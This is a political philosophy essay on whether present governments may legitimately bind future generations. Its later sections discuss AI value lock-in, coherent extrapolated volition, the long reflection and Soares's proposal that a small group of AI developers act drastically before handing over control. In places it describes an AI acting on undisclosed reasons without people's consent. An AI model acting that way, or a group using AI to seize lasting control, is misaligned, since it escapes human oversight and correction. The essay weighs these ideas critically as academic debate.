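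A company can reply that it isn't a government. Rawls would have had some sympathy, since he says in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that his requirement of public reason doesn't apply to civil society or to media of any kind. A newspaper may take a side on abortion because its readers can buy a different one. That defence works for an AI model as long as people can easily switch to one with different values. It is much weaker if most models have the same boundaries, and it fails when a public office uses a model to decide who gets a benefit, because the applicant can't apply to a different government.

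## From 2003: whether the living rule future people, and by what right

Someone who will be born in 2200 can do nothing about the decisions governments make in 2026, while a living person who dislikes her government's decisions can at least campaign against them. Whether those governments need a right to decide for future people seems to depend on whether they rule them at all, since legitimacy is usually something rulers owe to the people they rule.

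Ludvig Beckman, a Swedish political theorist, argued in *The Frontiers of Democracy* (2009) that present governments do not rule future people. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, quotes a later version of his argument, which goes roughly like this.

1. A law applies only as long as the government in power upholds it.
2. Future people will be free to change any law we leave them.
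3. If they keep a law, this is presumably because they want to.
4. So no law ever applies to future people unless they affirm it themselves.

"Only the future can enforce the law on the future," Beckman wrote. He concluded that the idea of one people exercising legal power over a later people is incoherent.

The living would still not be free to do as they please. A country that builds a nuclear power station near its border may owe its neighbours strict safety measures without owing them a vote, and Gosseries thinks we could have similar duties to future people. But if Beckman is right, a future person can complain only about how we treated her, not about our right to decide.

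John (2022), in *Chronopolitanism*, disagrees. He argues that the most promising accounts of legitimacy imply that states owe legitimacy to future generations as well as to present citizens. As Schmidt and Barrett describe his reasoning, a government needs legitimacy because it stands in some relation to its subjects, such as coercing or dominating them. Whichever relation this is, John thinks present governments also stand in it to people not yet born.

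Coercion is the hardest of these relations to extend across time. Gosseries compares it with the way states apply their laws abroad. France can punish a French citizen for a crime he committed overseas, because he may come home or have property there for a court to seize. But someone who breaks a 2026 law in 2200 cannot come back to face trial, and the police of 2026 cannot travel forward to arrest them. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that orders special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians abolish the duty in 2114, the people who wrote the law can do nothing about it. He concludes that leaving rules to future people does not amount to ruling them.

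Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025), in *Intergenerational Subjection*, reply that the dead can rule through living officials. This happens when past lawmakers meant to guide later people's behaviour, and later officials treat the inherited law as binding and can enforce it. Suppose a settler fences a field in the charter's two hundredth year, and a judge orders her to take the fence down because the charter makes all land common. Future people can repeal the charter together, but she can't do so alone. Beckman's third step treats a generation as one person who keeps only the laws they like. Jefferson had already pointed out that even a majority that wants to repeal a law often cannot.

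But the judge is alive, and the settler can ask him and the current assembly by what right they enforce the charter. *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (Beckman, 2025) still holds that governing people requires de facto authority over them, roughly the ability to get them to follow your rules, and that one generation is unlikely ever to have this over another. Both sides can accept that the founders wrote the rule and that living people enforce it, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the judge. The harder the charter is to amend, the more misleading it is to say that the living simply chose it.

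### A tax, an ice sheet and a language

Beckman's argument works best for something like a tax. Suppose a parliament introduces a land tax in 2026 that a simple majority can abolish at any time. If people are still paying it in 2126, the parliament of 2126 is responsible for it and needs a right to collect the money. The parliament of 2026 is then responsible for little except the tax's effects in the meantime.

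If the Greenland ice sheet melted completely, it would raise the sea by about seven metres, and no later parliament could undo the flooding as it could repeal a law. Governments could cause this without passing a law addressed to future people, merely by permitting enough coal, oil and gas to burn. If legitimacy concerns only legal commands, governments would need a right to ban people from a beach in 2200 but not to put it under water. Gosseries similarly argues that people can always defy or repeal a ban on landing on an island, but cannot visit the island if someone has destroyed it. He adds that not making a rule can determine the future as firmly as making one.

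According to Beckman's 2025 paper, Gosseries now holds that today's decisions govern future people. Beckman answers that imposing a burden on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. He is right that it isn't sufficient. The engineers of the first English railways chose a distance between the rails that much of the world still uses, but they did not govern today's passengers. However, it does not follow that a government needs no right to drown a coastline. In the ice case, public officials know roughly what will happen and could prevent it, and the effects on later people are enormous.

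Germany's Constitutional Court came close to this view in March 2021. It ruled that the country's climate law allowed so many emissions before 2030 that the cuts needed afterwards would endanger practically every kind of freedom. The case was brought by living people, many of them young, so the court could protect their freedom later in life without deciding whether Germany rules the unborn.

Language loss is the most awkward case for Beckman. Suppose a government bans a minority language from schools and punishes children who speak it. They stop using it with their own children, and after three generations nobody speaks it. Their descendants can easily lift the ban, but that will not make the language their mother tongue. They may recover part of it. The last native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974, and enthusiasts have since revived it using books and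 recordings. But most descendants of the banned speakers will probably not want the language back, because they grew up without it. Beckman presumes that people who leave the law as they found it do so because they want to, but in this case the original policy produced that preference.

In both the ice and the language cases, the living make a decision for later people, who cannot decline it. That is an imposition, whether or not we call it ruling, and somebody should have to justify it. John's conclusion is therefore persuasive if it means that governments need a justification that takes later people into account, but it needs more argument if it means that the right standard is democratic legitimacy, with votes and representatives.

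### Whether the living dominate posterity

John thinks relations such as domination can hold across time. In Pettit's sense, a slave is dominated even if his master leaves him alone. Schmidt and Barrett cite Smith (2013), Beckman (2016) and Katz (2017) for the claim that earlier generations can dominate later ones in this way. One can accept this and still deny that we rule the future, since a power to interfere with people is not the same as legal authority over them.

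If the claim is true, treating future people well doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we cut emissions, store our nuclear waste safely and leave a full treasury. The people of 2200 will be lucky, but they could not have stopped us from doing the opposite. In that respect they have less power than a slave, who can at least plead with his master or try to run away.

Ojanen (2019), in *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations*, applies the idea to climate change and to some proposed remedies, such as deliberately altering the climate. He argues that it also avoids the non-identity problem, because the right belongs to a generation, whoever its members are. It does avoid part of that problem, because a person can be subject to someone's unchecked power even if she would not have existed without it, so she need not show that she would otherwise have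 had a better life.

But the living cannot give up this power as a master can free a slave, because we cannot change the fact that the people of 2200 will be born after us. Even a generation that refused to have children would be using this power, and more drastically than any other. If people do wrong only when they could have done otherwise, then having the power is not in itself wrong. Each generation also has the same power over the next, so the accusation would apply to nearly everyone in history, as both master and slave, which makes it seem less serious.

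Ojanen answers that the wrong is the freedom to use the power arbitrarily, and that people can limit this freedom. A parliament could require ministers to publish a bill's long-term effects before it votes, or let courts strike down laws that do irreparable damage. These precautions are sensible, but living people would operate all of them. On Pettit's account, a person escapes domination by sharing control of the power over her. If a slave-owners' association expelled its cruellest members, slaves would be safer but still enslaved. Checks among the living can likewise protect later people but cannot make them our equals.

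Limits can still reduce how much power the living have. The founders of the settlement cannot avoid influencing later settlers, but they can easily avoid building a water system that enforces common ownership forever. Nobody can give up all power over the future, but that does not excuse the founders for going out of their way to acquire more. Ojanen also says that any limits a generation sets for posterity's sake must remain open to amendment, or they become another way of controlling future people.

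### Justice, emergencies and high stakes

If some impositions on future people are unavoidable, there may be ways to justify them without anyone's consent. One is to meet a minimum standard of justice. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2003 that a state is legitimate when it does this. According to Schmidt and Barrett, one of his central arguments is that a state is so powerful and dangerous that only something as important as justice could justify creating one.

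This standard is easier to apply to the unborn than consent or a vote. Nobody knows which religion or land law the people of 2200 will prefer, but they will almost certainly need food and not want to be slaves. A government that knowingly leaves them without habitable land therefore fails this standard, whatever its voters think.

Very different futures can meet this standard. Common land and private estates may both give everyone a decent life and protect basic rights, so the standard cannot settle which system the founders should choose, or whether they may make their choice permanent. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, could strengthen it. If justice matters enough to be a condition of legitimacy, perhaps the value of the long-term future does too, and a state would be legitimate only if it pursued that value properly. But this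 would make the standard much more contentious, because people who disagree about land can agree that nobody should starve, but may agree on little about what would make the next thousand years valuable.

Another possible route is Ross Mittiga's argument that emergencies can legitimate extra powers, even authoritarian ones. *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency* explains that, for Mittiga (2022), a state's most basic task is to provide a minimum of safety. In his view, individual rights and an inclusive government may be essential in normal times, but they count towards legitimacy only once the state has done this. He sets aside the question of whether dictatorships protect the climate better than democracies do.

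In a flood, this is quite plausible. Few people would object if a mayor took private boats to rescue families from their roofs before the council had time to vote. But the mayor is mostly protecting the people whose rights he limits, he can give the boats back, and everyone can see when the water has gone down. A government that suspended elections in 2026 to protect people in 2300 would meet none of these conditions. It would also need to show that the suspension made people safer, so Mittiga eventually has to address how well authoritarian governments perform. Schmidt and Barrett report that these governments have poor environmental records and that one index found a strong positive correlation between democracy and concern for future generations. Wealth may make both easier, but the correlation still doesn't support suspending democracy.

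In 2017 John Halstead argued that nearly all the major theories of democracy imply that we should use whatever procedure gives the best results when the moral stakes are high enough. His argument does not require an emergency. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has to choose between two dam designs, one of which will fail and drown everyone. Voters would pick the safe design 60% of the time and engineers 95% of the time. Holding a vote would add 35 percentage points to the risk of disaster, or 35,000 expected deaths, so even someone who cares a great deal about political equality could let the engineers decide.

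The argument is much less helpful to people who want to settle a society's values. There are tests for dams, but Schmidt and Barrett point out that experts may be little better than anyone else at working out how to improve the very long run. Permanence also changes the calculation. Suppose a vote on land law goes wrong 40% of the time, but later votes correct the mistake within 60 years. The expected cost is 24 years of bad law. A panel of experts that goes wrong only 10% of the time, but whose decision nobody can reverse, has an expected cost of 100 years of bad law over the first thousand. (Reversibility would not help with the dam, because nobody would be left to hold the second vote.)

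High stakes also do not give anyone a general right to rule. The engineers may choose the dam, but this does not entitle them to run the city afterwards. Every group that wants to shape the whole future can say that the stakes are enormous. Sepúlveda believed that millions of souls were at stake. If such a belief were enough to set procedure aside, the people most convinced of their own importance would have the best claim to power.

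### Including everyone affected or subjected

A more democratic approach is to widen the electorate. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. The all-subjected principle limits that influence to people the decision binds or coerces. Both seem at first to include people not yet born. In *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, Emmelhainz (2018) argues that future members of a political community are also its subjects, so a government that leaves them out can be at most partly legitimate. He compares such a government to societies that were democratic for white citizens and tyrannical for everyone else.

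Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* sets out the problem for the all-affected principle.

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part in our decisions.
4. So the principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher, defends the principle by using the non-identity problem to deny the second claim. If distant people owe their existence to our decisions and their lives are worth living, those decisions do not make them worse off, and so do not affect them. Nor can we affect the people who might have existed instead, because they never will exist. If we dispose of nuclear waste carelessly, Tännsjö says, the people who live with it should be glad that we did, since otherwise they would not exist. He still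 thinks the disposal would be wrong, but not because it goes against anyone's interests.

This makes the principle consistent, but with a serious drawback. Tännsjö accepts that someone who hides a tin of poisoned food can harm a stranger who finds it generations later, because hiding a tin need not alter who is born. A national waste policy does alter who is born, so by this reasoning it affects nobody in the distant future, even if it poisons a whole region. The more thoroughly a decision reshapes the future, the fewer people have a claim to influence that decision, which is the opposite of what the principle was meant to achieve. Ojanen also doubts that people must favour whatever brought them into existence.

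The all-subjected principle has a different weakness. It gives future people no claim to a say if Beckman is right that we cannot rule them. If he is wrong, as Gosseries observes, we might owe them a say over a law about the colour of future ice creams but not over whether humanity survives. Neither principle seems to pick out the decisions that most need justifying to future people.

Even if future people had a claim to a say, someone else would have to exercise it for them. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10,000 future people for every person alive today. If each future person had a proxy vote, the tiny minority casting those votes would outvote everyone else alive on every question, even though the voting rule was meant to prevent minority power.

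Beckman also objects, in a chapter of *Representing the Absent* (edited by Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati, 2023), that a people governs itself only if it also controls the constitution, which determines what it may decide. An elected colonial assembly is not democratic if a foreign governor can remove any subject from its agenda. Beckman argues that these requirements are multiplied rather than added, so a political system that scores zero on one scores zero overall. Future people cannot join a revolution in 2026 or sit among the officials who determine what counts as valid law. Representing them without giving them control of the constitution would therefore add nothing to democratic legitimacy.

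This is too strict, since colonial subjects with a limited assembly may be better able to resist than those with none. Future people also need control over their own constitution when they arrive, not over the constitution of 2026, and the living can help them get it. A government that leaves them an amendable constitution gives them more power than one that reserves ten seats for their supposed representatives but makes the constitution permanent.

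### Commissioners for future generations

In practice, states have mostly given future people advocates who have no vote. The Blog of the APA (2025), run by the American Philosophical Association, lists Finland, Wales, Singapore and Uruguay among the places that have tried some kind of institution for future people.

One of the best-known examples is the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their actions. It also created a commissioner to advise them and monitor their progress. The commissioner can review how a body makes its decisions and recommend changes. The body must publish a response and take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative. The commissioner cannot veto a law, stop a project or fine anybody.

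Hungary's first office was stronger. In 2008 its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as commissioner for future generations. Until the end of 2011 he could investigate complaints, demand documents, call on polluters to stop and take some disputes to court. He could also ask for official decisions to be suspended if they threatened irreparable environmental damage. A 2011 law then reduced the post to a deputy under a general human rights commissioner.

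Marcel Szabó, who held the reduced post from 2012 to 2016, describes its powers in the volume edited by Ruiz Fabri and colleagues. The deputy can propose an investigation and take part in it, but only the commissioner can open one. The commissioner must explain any refusal in an annual report to parliament, though Szabó knew of no refusals. The two officials issued thirteen joint reports in 2020, but these reports are not binding. The officials have had more influence through the Constitutional Court. In 2020, after the commissioner petitioned it with the deputy's agreement, the court found parts of a forestry law unconstitutional because they put the owners' interests ahead of environmental protection.

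Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, regard an ombudsman's inability to punish or compel as an advantage because it makes the office easier to reconcile with democracy and more acceptable to governments. That seems right, because an adviser whom parliament can overrule only makes suggestions to the living, who remain responsible for what they decide. But a government that wants to ignore its adviser usually can. A commissioner with a veto would protect future people better when she was right, but her mistakes would do more harm, and future people could not dismiss her.

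Living people also choose the commissioner. In Wales, ministers appoint her, and she then examines their work. In Hungary, parliament elected the commissioner by a two-thirds majority, which normally forces parties to agree on someone. But in 2010 one alliance alone won two-thirds of the seats, so it could redesign the office without the opposition. In 2011 it also passed a new constitution with only its own votes. That constitution requires the state to preserve farmland, forests, water and the nation's cultural assets for future generations. Later Hungarians will surely want clean water, but it is much less certain that they will want the cultural heritage that one alliance valued in 2011.

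The philosopher Anja Karnein has warned that representatives of future people may promote their own agenda, because nobody can contradict them. Even sincere representatives will disagree. When the Welsh government proposed a new motorway around Newport, Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, partly because of its environmental effects. Its supporters thought it would bring jobs and growth, which would also benefit future people, and a planning inspector recommended building it. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road in 2019 because of its cost and environmental damage. He may well have been right, but nobody could have established that by asking what future people wanted, since both sides could claim to speak for them.

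Szabó suggests that such offices should concentrate on conserving options. This is better than asking a commissioner to guess what people in 2200 will prefer, and it gives her a good reason to oppose the loss of a species or an aquifer. It helped less at Newport, because building the road would have damaged wetlands and not building it would have left later drivers with fewer routes.

A government might avoid some of these disputes if the living already agreed on what to protect. The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors across the English-speaking world for *Protecting Future Generations* (2021). On average, the professors wanted the law to protect people living more than 100 years from now over three times as much as they thought it currently did, and roughly as much as they thought it protected people alive today. About 72% considered legal mechanisms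 among the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. Schmidt and Barrett report that later work by Martínez and Winter found that most laypeople also favoured much stronger protection.

Law professors have some professional reason to believe in the power of law, and survey respondents can ask for more protection without giving anything up. Still, if the wider finding holds up, laws that protect future people could have more support among present citizens than politicians assume. That support would help make the laws legitimate to the citizens who pay for them, but it would not show that future people had agreed to anything. It also would not help a commissioner decide what to recommend when one group wants nuclear power for the sake of the climate in 2150 and another wants to spare people in 5000 from guarding the waste.

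## From 2004: leaving the choice to a later and better-informed judgment

A commissioner who cannot tell what people in the year 5000 will want might try to leave the decision to them, but this works only if they will still be able to make it. Since about 2004, several writers, mostly concerned with artificial intelligence, have argued that one generation may soon cause lock-in, settling the matter for all later generations. They propose that for now we choose only a good way of deciding humanity's ends later.

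### How values could become permanent

Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died and their successors wanted different things. Rival states defeated some tyrannies, and in others soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argued that advanced AI could remove these limits. Hanson (2022) quotes the main steps in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. People can copy software exactly, so an AI with fixed goals could outlast any computer it ran on. Rulers could build such AIs to pursue their own values, and if those values came to dominate the world, no competing group would be left to overthrow them. With such AIs, the settlement's founders would not need to worry that a later engineer might refuse to shut off the water.

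Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts most of this. He points out that cities and nations also outlive their members, yet their values change, and that old software tends to decay. He also argues that a long life doesn't explain how one power would defeat all the others. He thinks only a single AI that improves itself extremely fast might explain it, which he considers unlikely. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), add that lock-in would require an institution strong enough to dominate everyone else. They see no obvious way for one to emerge from a democracy, whose many groups would have little reason to accept it.

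These are fair reasons to doubt that lock-in is likely. But cities are a weak comparison, because their values change largely as new people replace old ones, and replacing a machine with exact copies would not change its values. Democracies have also given up power before, as Germany's parliament did in 1933. Lock-in is worth some effort to avoid even if it is improbable, because nobody could ever correct a mistake that was locked in.

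### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asked what goal people should give to an AI far more capable than they are. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat humanity's wishes in roughly the same way.

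1. For everyone now alive, the machine predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It also predicts how they would influence one another as they matured together.
2. It looks for wishes on which these improved selves agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of people may cancel a weak one held by 60%.
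3. It acts only where they agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
4. It can replace itself with whatever procedure people would have preferred.

While writing, Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether the machine should start out with the rules in the second and third steps. His later account of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates agreement with a simple example. After thinking about it, nearly everyone would still want not to be killed, but people would keep disagreeing about pizza toppings. The machine should therefore prevent killing and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

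His best argument for the scheme resembles Locke's argument from symmetry, but concerns programmers rather than princes. Suppose al-Qaeda's programmers were building such a machine and were cautious enough to fear they might be wrong about something important. It would be useless for you to advise them to program it with liberal values, or for them to advise you to program it with the Qur'an. But either side could usefully advise the other to include everybody and let them think further. If the builders followed this advice, rival groups would also have less reason to fight over who builds the machine first.

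The scheme relies on hypothetical consent, but most of the people whose consent it assumes are awake and able to answer for themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that among humans, Fred's refusal should be final if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. He would trust the machine to go further than a person may. He says its conclusions would have no moral authority and nobody would have to agree with them, but the machine would still act on them. He also guesses that it would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. The motive is considerate, but a government that acted on undisclosed reasons would fail the publicity test, and it is hard to see why a machine that did the same should pass.

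No individual could opt out at the start. Yudkowsky argued that people who began with a collective decision could later choose to go their separate ways, but if each person began with a separate domain, there might be no way to change the rules between them. He also worried about infants, whose own wishes may not include growing up. He conceded that he was wrong to choose this design if strict libertarians are right about consent.

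Yudkowsky's proposal allowed the programmers to stop the machine before its launch became final, but not to adjust its conclusions. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This might catch a disastrous malfunction, but it would also let people today veto moral progress. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, and thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

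A worse problem is that the majority might be cruel. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which 80% of people, even after reflection, would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. In 2004 he refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because writing one would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else. Arbital offers a compromise in which the machine would also work out what the project's contributors would want on reflection. If they would reject humanity's verdict, the machine would try again, leaving out any part of people's reflective selves that would ignore others if it had unchecked power. If they would reject this version too, the machine would shut down.

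Some safeguard against torture seems right, but this one gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, so the scheme no longer treats everyone alike.

It also does not count everyone. Arbital includes small children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because they will be present in the future that the machine shapes. It leaves out the dead, partly because they cannot protest or withdraw their support. People born in 2100 will be present too, but they can enter the calculation only if the living happen to care about them. A practical reason is that the machine's actions will affect who is born, so nobody could list them in advance. Even so, the ability to protest is a poor test of whom to count in a scheme meant to be fair to people who have no power.

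### Taking centuries to decide

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity do the reflecting itself. His plan, quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and comparable disasters to a low level and keeps it there. It then begins a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards tries to achieve it. MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on the reflection before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or spreading across the stars.

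Ord expected most of life to continue during this period, without everyone becoming a philosopher. He compared the period to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists pursued some projects for centuries. People would need enough confidence about each irreversible step before taking it, but they would not have to wait for a complete theory of the good.

This has a clear advantage over Yudkowsky's machine, because living people would make the arguments and could answer them. Later generations could also take part. But somebody would have to protect the process in the meantime. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Ord suggested delaying dangerous options, or requiring a large supermajority for them, instead of banning them permanently.

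Such rules, like a constitutional ban on abolishing elections, are easiest to defend when they protect later people's ability to choose. But they still impose a burden on the people who have to wait. People who want to settle another star system in 2300 may die of old age while the discussion goes on, and a decision in their favour in 2600 would not help them.

### Acting first and handing over later

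Ord's plan begins with a safe world but does not depend on any particular group to make it safe. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) considers what happens if only a few people can. He would prefer a competent worldwide effort, but he expects that a small group of AI developers may have to take some drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world. He argues that this would not entitle them to decide what happens next. He thinks it would be a tragedy if we fixed our morals permanently, just as it would have been if the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago. The group should therefore pass the decision to a process that leaves room for moral growth.

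Soares is right that the group would not be neutral if it stood by while the world ended. But his reasons for trusting it are weak. He expects that anyone who can make advanced AI safe will be unusually sensible, and says that the serious researchers he knows want to avoid imposing their own values. Mill had similar confidence in his colleagues at the East India Company. Soares would also let the group decide when the emergency was over, with no deadline and no outside judge.

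In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill proposed a broader goal, "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who does not know what career she wants but knows a good education will help. A viatopia might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and ways for better arguments to win over time. The long reflection is one possible version, but MacAskill now thinks reflection might not take long if AI did much of the work.

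He also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If the best feasible outcome scores 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, puts the expected value of the future at only 5% to 10% of what it might be, even if humanity survives. On a similar scale, then, present society falls far short of the 50% threshold.

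The list of good conditions is sensible, but it may be no easier to agree on than a utopia. David Mathers asked in a comment why people who are bad at describing a perfect society should be better at describing one that leads to it. He also noted that the essay did not mention concentrations of power or wealth. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning.

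All these proposals leave a great deal undecided, but each also settles something at the start.

| Proposal | Who starts it | Whose views enter it | Who may leave | What its design already fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The programmers | Everyone alive, as they would be after reflection | Nobody at first, unless people would collectively choose to allow it | What counts as knowing more, and how to combine wishes |
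| Long reflection | Whoever makes the world safe enough | People alive while it lasts | Nobody who wants to take an irreversible step early | Argument comes first, and irreversible steps wait |
| Handover after an emergency | The few who prevent the disaster | Whoever their chosen process includes | Nobody can decline the first step | What counts as a healthy process |
| Viatopia | Left open | Left open | Depends on the version, though in one people may move freely between communities | A scale for comparing whole futures, and the 50% mark |

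### Why neutrality depends on agreement

Suppose all 1,000 settlers would come to favour common land if they thought about it long enough, however they went about it. It would then hardly matter who organised the discussion or how that person counted the votes. Now suppose that after any amount of thought, 600 would mildly favour common land and 400 would strongly favour private estates. Whoever chose the counting rule would then decide the land law, because private estates win by 800 to 600 if each strong preference counts double, while common land wins by 600 to 400 if all preferences count equally.

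The organiser could refuse to act unless people agree, as Yudkowsky's machine does. But this favours whatever system the settlers already have, just as Jefferson's laws do when they last until they are repealed.

A commenter on Soares's essay made this objection more generally, arguing that there are many ways to let values develop and that people can choose between them only by using values they already hold. He compared this to extending a railway past the last station on a shared line, where the existing track does not show which way to continue. A defender of Soares replied that people would probably converge on serious questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and could live differently where they did not. The defender's example of convergence was that Catholicism would not survive reflection because it is false. Catholics would hardly accept that as a neutral starting point, and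 they could reasonably suspect the organisers of treating a loss of faith as a sign that the reflection was going well.

### If there are moral truths

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that reflection would probably not lead people to agree, even under reasonably good conditions. They ask whether most people with power would both reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it.

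If moral realism is true, people at least have something to converge on. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the truth would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, and far from what they already wanted to do. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong must give a person some motive to avoid it. If it must, people may prefer not to find out what is right, much as some avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If it need not, people may learn the truth and ignore it, like someone who believes he ought to give more and doesn't. Yudkowsky's machine would not help in the second case, because it acts on what people would want, and they would know what was right without wanting to do it.

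A hopeful reply is that future people will be enormously rich and, once they have everything they want for themselves, may spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this some weight, but point out that billionaires already have more money than they can easily spend on themselves. At a 5% return, the world's billionaires would earn about $800 billion a year, but they give away around $50 billion, about 6% of that.

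Past moral progress is another reason for hope. Britain abolished slavery although many powerful people profited from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that victims of discrimination could often protest and organise, while the about 200 million chickens people kill every day cannot. People might also design artificial minds that never complain about serving them. These are good reasons to doubt that progress will continue by itself. The claim that the truth would seem alien is more speculative, since nobody can say how strange an undiscovered truth is.

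### If there are none

If moral realism is false, there is no independent truth for everyone to reach. The simplest subjectivist view treats a better outcome as one you prefer, so everyone else would have to adopt your present preferences. A more careful subjectivist might say the better outcome is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask who decides what counts as ideal. A single correct way to reflect would be the kind of objective standard that subjectivists doubt. If everyone chooses their own way, they may differ in how much weight they give their first intuitions, or in how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

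Even two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, may want very different futures, because they may disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind can have them. Future technology could create experiences that nobody has ever had, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the chance of agreement to the chance that two people pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

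They do not think present agreement is a good guide. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any aim, and people may disagree more once they have plenty of both. Similarly, two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but they can be very far apart after a hundred miles.

This argument is strong against anyone who expects reflection to produce one detailed plan for the universe. But MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard. They think only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so people who agree about most things may still miss that range. Someone who thinks many different futures would be excellent needs much less convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not give up on a good future, which they think is most likely to come from trade between groups that continue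 to disagree.

Their argument still allows for agreement about disasters, since people who want different things can all want to avoid extinction or a permanent dictatorship. So a process of this kind could be fairly neutral when it prevents something that nearly everyone would reject, but much less neutral when it chooses what to do with the future.

### People who do not want to explore

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill presumes to act as humanity's "partial" legislator, though neither the living nor the unborn have authorised him. Schliesser accepts that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. But MacAskill wants the future to be open-minded and morally exploratory, and Schliesser thinks he gives too little attention to people who are neither. Real tolerance of moral disagreement would have to include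 people who are close-minded or who think moral experiments are dangerous. Forcing them to take part in something they find repugnant would violate their consciences, and they would probably resist.

An essay in Prospect supports MacAskill's approach, arguing that a society should protect broad habits of reason, reflection and empathy rather than commit entirely to a particular political, sexual or religious morality. This is much better than fixing a detailed moral code. But an Amish farmer may think that constant re-examination ruins a good life, and he would then see a society devoted to moral exploration as taking sides.

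The accusation of legislating is too strong for a book, which readers can put down. It would become more serious if a government or an AI company adopted MacAskill's ideas. MacAskill's reply, which Schliesser quotes, is that if everyone could see that nobody was going to lock in any values, rival groups would have less reason to race for control by neglecting safety or using force. Close-minded people would benefit too, since they might otherwise lose the race. That benefit gives them a reason to accept a ban on lock-in, but not to let anyone encourage their children to experiment.

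### Who would enforce the wait

MacAskill suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from taking over a market. Hanson's main fear, in reply, is that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to make everyone reflect, could itself freeze the world's values, the outcome such rules are meant to prevent. He suspects that many people like these rules because they fear their own values would lose in open competition.

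The enforcers would need a great deal of power because even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some group escapes control and does something irreversible. The chance that this happens at least once is about 18% over 200 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. A reflection lasting many centuries would need better control than that, and tightening control would bring the enforcers closer to being the permanent rulers whom everyone wanted to avoid.

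Countries can sometimes exercise restraint without a world government. Since 1961 the Antarctic Treaty has barred new territorial claims on the continent, with no central authority to enforce it. But Antarctica is cold and expensive to exploit, so countries have given up little by waiting, and they might be less patient about the resources of other planets.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think a long reflection would also have to stop economic growth. They say an economy growing at 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years (the exact figure is about 369). They argue that such growth would transform society, so people would have to prevent radical change in order to spend 200 years preparing for it. Even at 1% a year, the economy would be more than seven times larger after 200 years.

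Ord can answer that he wants to delay irreversible steps, not growth. People could become 369 times richer without choosing a permanent set of values or claiming other galaxies. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because wealth would also make irreversible steps cheaper. A project that only a superpower could afford in 2100 might be affordable to a large club by 2300, and the enforcers would then have to watch far more people.

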